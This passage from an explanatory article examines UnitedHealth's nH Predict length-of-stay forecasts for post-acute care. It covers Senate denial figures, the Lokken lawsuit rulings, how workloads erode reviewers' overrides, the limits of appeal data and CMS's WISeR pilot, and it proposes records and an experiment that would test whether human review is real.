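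One percent of a 17-day forecast is about four hours, so the target makes sense only as an average over many patients, and even then it could leave little room for judgement. Suppose a coordinator has 50 patients, each forecast to need 17 days. The forecasts are right on average, but individual needs vary with a standard deviation of 8 days. If every patient stayed exactly as long as necessary, the coordinator's average would fall within 1% of the forecast only about 12% of the time. Even if the target were missed only when the average ran more than 1% over the forecast, the coordinator would miss it about 44% of the time.

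The same target is easier to meet over a larger group. With 2,000 patients, the average stay would fall within 1% of the forecast about two thirds of the time, so a company could use the comparison to check whether its forecasts are right for a whole region. If the target were set for one employee, it would mostly penalise them for chance variation, and they could meet it reliably only by fitting patients' stays to the forecast.

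Enforcing the forecast would also make it look more accurate than it is. If coverage ends on the predicted day and the patient goes home because they cannot pay, the record shows a correct prediction. If the developer later trained the model on that record, future forecasts would be based partly on the shortened stay, as if it showed what patients need.

### What the Senate subcommittee found

The subcommittee's majority staff obtained internal documents and denial figures from UnitedHealthcare (UnitedHealth's insurance business), Humana and CVS. The figures concern prior authorisation, in which a patient needs the insurer's approval before care begins. The table shows the share of requests that UnitedHealthcare initially denied.

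| Type of care | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Long-term acute care hospital | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| All three | 8.7% | 10.9% | 16.3% | 22.7% |

UnitedHealthcare's denials for skilled nursing facilities rose from about 3,000 a year to about 34,000. Over the same period, its denial rate for all kinds of care barely changed, from 7.3% to 7.6%, so a regulator who saw only the overall rate would have missed the increase.

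These figures do not show that nH Predict caused the increase. They count refusals to admit patients, whereas the main allegation about the tool is that it cut stays short. UnitedHealthcare said in a 2022 presentation that coordinators complete nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement, but it told the subcommittee that the tool did not make admission decisions. The company also says that naviHealth does not use the tool for rehabilitation facilities or long-term hospitals, where denial rates also rose steeply.

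Comparisons with the other insurers also make it harder to link denials to one algorithm. Humana had worked with naviHealth since 2017, yet it denied only 6.3% of requests for skilled nursing facilities in 2022, a slightly smaller share than in 2019. CVS denied a larger share of these requests than UnitedHealthcare in every year. The subcommittee called the denial rates troubling whether they resulted from "predictive technology or human discretion", and did not attribute them to one algorithm.

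Its evidence on a different UnitedHealthcare tool shows how hard it is to interpret a change in denials. In 2021 an internal committee learned that a model for sorting requests had made reviews faster and increased denials. According to the minutes, denials rose because reviewers found evidence against approval that the original review had missed. This may be true, but denials would also rise if the tool directed reviewers only to reasons for refusal. The company could have checked whether the tool also found overlooked evidence for approval.

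More denials do not necessarily mean worse care, either. The Senate report cites studies, mostly with data from 2018 or earlier, in which Medicare Advantage members used less post-acute care than people in traditional Medicare but did equally well or better. Researchers cannot tell whether an insurer has cut waste or necessary care without knowing what happened to the patients whose coverage it denied.

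### What the courts have ruled

The main case, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, began in November 2023. Lokken, aged 91, had broken his leg and ankle. According to Potter, UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). The two surviving claims concern the insurer's contract with its members, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" made coverage decisions. At this stage, the judge had to treat the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so the ruling does not establish that an algorithm denied anyone care.

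The contract claims concern whether people made the decisions, as the company had promised, and not directly whether those people decided well. A physician could have signed a denial after spending a minute confirming the forecast or after examining the whole file, so the court may have to decide how much review the promise required.

In a second ruling, the *Order* (2026) of 9 March, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to hand over many internal records. These include documents on the goals of nH Predict, on whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, and on its oversight by the company's AI Review Board. UnitedHealth must also produce evaluations, pay records and disciplinary records, going back to November 2017, for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on post-acute care. It does not have to produce the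 tool's source code or underlying data. The magistrate judge left for later the question of whether nH Predict determines coverage.

In August UnitedHealth Group asked to add a defence based on the filed rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits that would undermine rates filed with a regulator (*Defendants’ Motion to Amend*, 2026). The US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed the change on 1 September and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name the experts who will help the court decide whether the case can proceed on behalf of all affected members. When Potter reviewed the case in late September, the central factual dispute was still unresolved. Humana faces a similar lawsuit over nH Predict.

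### How an override disappears

The EU's AI Act requires deployers to give overseers the authority to act, but the case of Poland's employment advisers showed that authority is of little use without time to use it.

Suppose a reviewer has 450 minutes a day. Agreeing with the forecast takes 10 minutes, while disagreeing takes 40 because the reviewer must call the facility and write a justification.

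| Cases per day | Minutes needed to agree with every forecast | Overrides that fit in the remaining time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 300 | 5 |
| 40 | 400 | 1 |
| 45 | 450 | 0 |

Raising the workload by a third, from 30 cases to 40, cuts the possible override rate from 17% to 2.5%, even though the rules stay the same and nobody tells the reviewer to agree. In a separate lawsuit against the insurer Cigna, the plaintiffs allege a more extreme version, in which doctors used a system called PxDx to deny claims in batches at about one a second, too fast to have read the files.

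Disagreeing with a recommendation takes more work partly because organisations often ask staff to justify disagreement but not agreement, though there is no public evidence that naviHealth had such a rule. If reviewers had to explain every decision by referring to the patient's condition, agreeing would take almost as long as disagreeing. This would also slow down easy cases, so an insurer might require full reasons only when it ends or refuses care.

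The possibility of discipline makes overruling the forecast a personal risk. A coordinator who extends a stay misses that month's target, and a manager can see it. If the coordinator follows the forecast and the patient falls at home three weeks later, the fall may never appear in the coordinator's evaluation. A cautious coordinator would therefore follow the forecast even when they believed it was wrong. Training them to recognise automation bias would not help, because they have already noticed the error.

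### What appeals can show

Patients can appeal a denial. When an insurer ends coverage of a stay, the first appeal goes to an independent organisation. When an insurer refuses prior authorisation, it first reconsiders its own decision, and an independent organisation reviews the case only if the insurer upholds the denial.

The claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" comes from such appeals. The lawsuit alleges that patients won more than 90% of their appeals but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean about 20 appeals and 18 reversals. These figures don't show how many, if any, of the other 9,980 denials were wrong.

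If patients appeal a share *a* of denials and win a share *r* of those appeals, and every appeal reaches the right answer, the share of all denials that were wrong lies between

*ar* and *ar* + (1 − *a*).

The table applies this to the lawsuit's figures and to newer ones from the health department's inspector general. The newer figures, taken from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), cover several insurers and concern prior authorisation.

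| Denials | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Possible share of all denials that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict, as alleged | 0.2% | 90% | 0.2% to almost 100% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facilities | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% |
| Long-term care hospitals | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% |

Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the reversal rate would overstate the share of all denials that were wrong. But some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal or have no relative to help them. Even the lower limits are uncertain, because a reversal does not always mean the denial was wrong. KFF points out that an insurer may reverse its own denial because being overruled by an independent body would hurt the plan's quality rating.

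The pool of appeals could become even less representative if insurers learn to predict which denials patients will appeal. The Senate report found that a UnitedHealthcare working group met in December 2022 to explore using machine learning to identify denials that patients would probably appeal. An insurer could use such predictions to correct bad denials early. It could also avoid denying care to people who are likely to appeal, and its reversal rate would then fall even though nothing had improved for other patients.

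Appeals are also slow. The inspector general found that an initial denial delayed post-acute care by five to six days on average. The lawsuit alleges that some patients who won an appeal soon received another denial, and that UnitedHealth prevented a final ruling by paying the few claims that reached the last stages of appeal. Appeals also cannot reveal when a plan approved unnecessary care, because nobody appeals an approval.

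A random sample gives a better estimate. In 2022 the inspector general reported that, in a sample of prior authorisation requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had denied in 2019, 13% met Medicare's rules. That figure covers many kinds of care and does not measure the accuracy of nH Predict, but the same method would work for it. If independent physicians reviewed about 480 randomly chosen denials and found a similar error rate, the estimate would be accurate to within about three percentage points.

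### Medicare's own experiment

In January 2026, traditional Medicare began its own test of AI-assisted prior authorisation, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). In six states, technology companies review requests for a limited set of services that CMS considers prone to waste. CMS says software may support the review, but only licensed clinicians may decide that a request fails Medicare's rules.

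This is much like the formal rule at naviHealth. The financial incentive is also similar, because the companies receive a share of the spending they avert. CMS plans to run the test for six years, and there is not yet good evidence on how it affects patients or how often its clinicians overrule the software. A fall in spending would not settle either question, since it could result from careful review or from routine agreement with the software.

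### Records that would show whether review is real

An insurer or a regulator could check whether reviewers exercise judgement by keeping four kinds of record for each case.

| Record | Sign of real review | Why it is not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Decisions depart from the forecast when the patient's condition does | A low rate may mean that the forecasts are good |
| Time per case | Difficult cases take longer | An open file does not prove that anyone is reading it |
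| Reasons for agreeing and disagreeing | They refer to the patient's current condition | Staff can paste in standard phrases |
| Outcomes after overrides | Patients who got extra days needed them | Patients who get extra days are usually sicker to begin with |

The dates on which coverage ends would be especially useful for checking whether the forecast influences decisions. In the earlier example, with a forecast of 17 days and a standard deviation of 8, about 15% of stays should end on days 16 to 18 if each patient stays as long as necessary. If half of all stays ended on those days, the forecast would almost certainly be influencing the decisions. One denial on day 17 after a forecast of 16.6 days proves little, but a few hundred stays could show whether there is such a pattern.

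UnitedHealth has offered the plaintiffs data on members' claims and a sample of their files, which might allow such a check. The public has much less information, because insurers do not yet have to report prior authorisation figures for each type of service. KFF reports that CMS began a pilot in 2026 and expects to require these figures from 2027, but that the data will not be available for several years. Denial rates by service would help regulators decide where to look, though they would not show how reviewers reached their decisions.

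An experiment could test the company's claim that nH Predict only guides care. For a random half of patients, the insurer would hide the forecast from coordinators and medical directors and suspend any target based on it. If coverage ended at about the same time in both groups, the forecast would have little influence on coverage. If stays were shorter when staff saw the forecast, the insurer could compare falls, returns to hospital and deaths in the two groups to find out whether the shorter stays had harmed patients.
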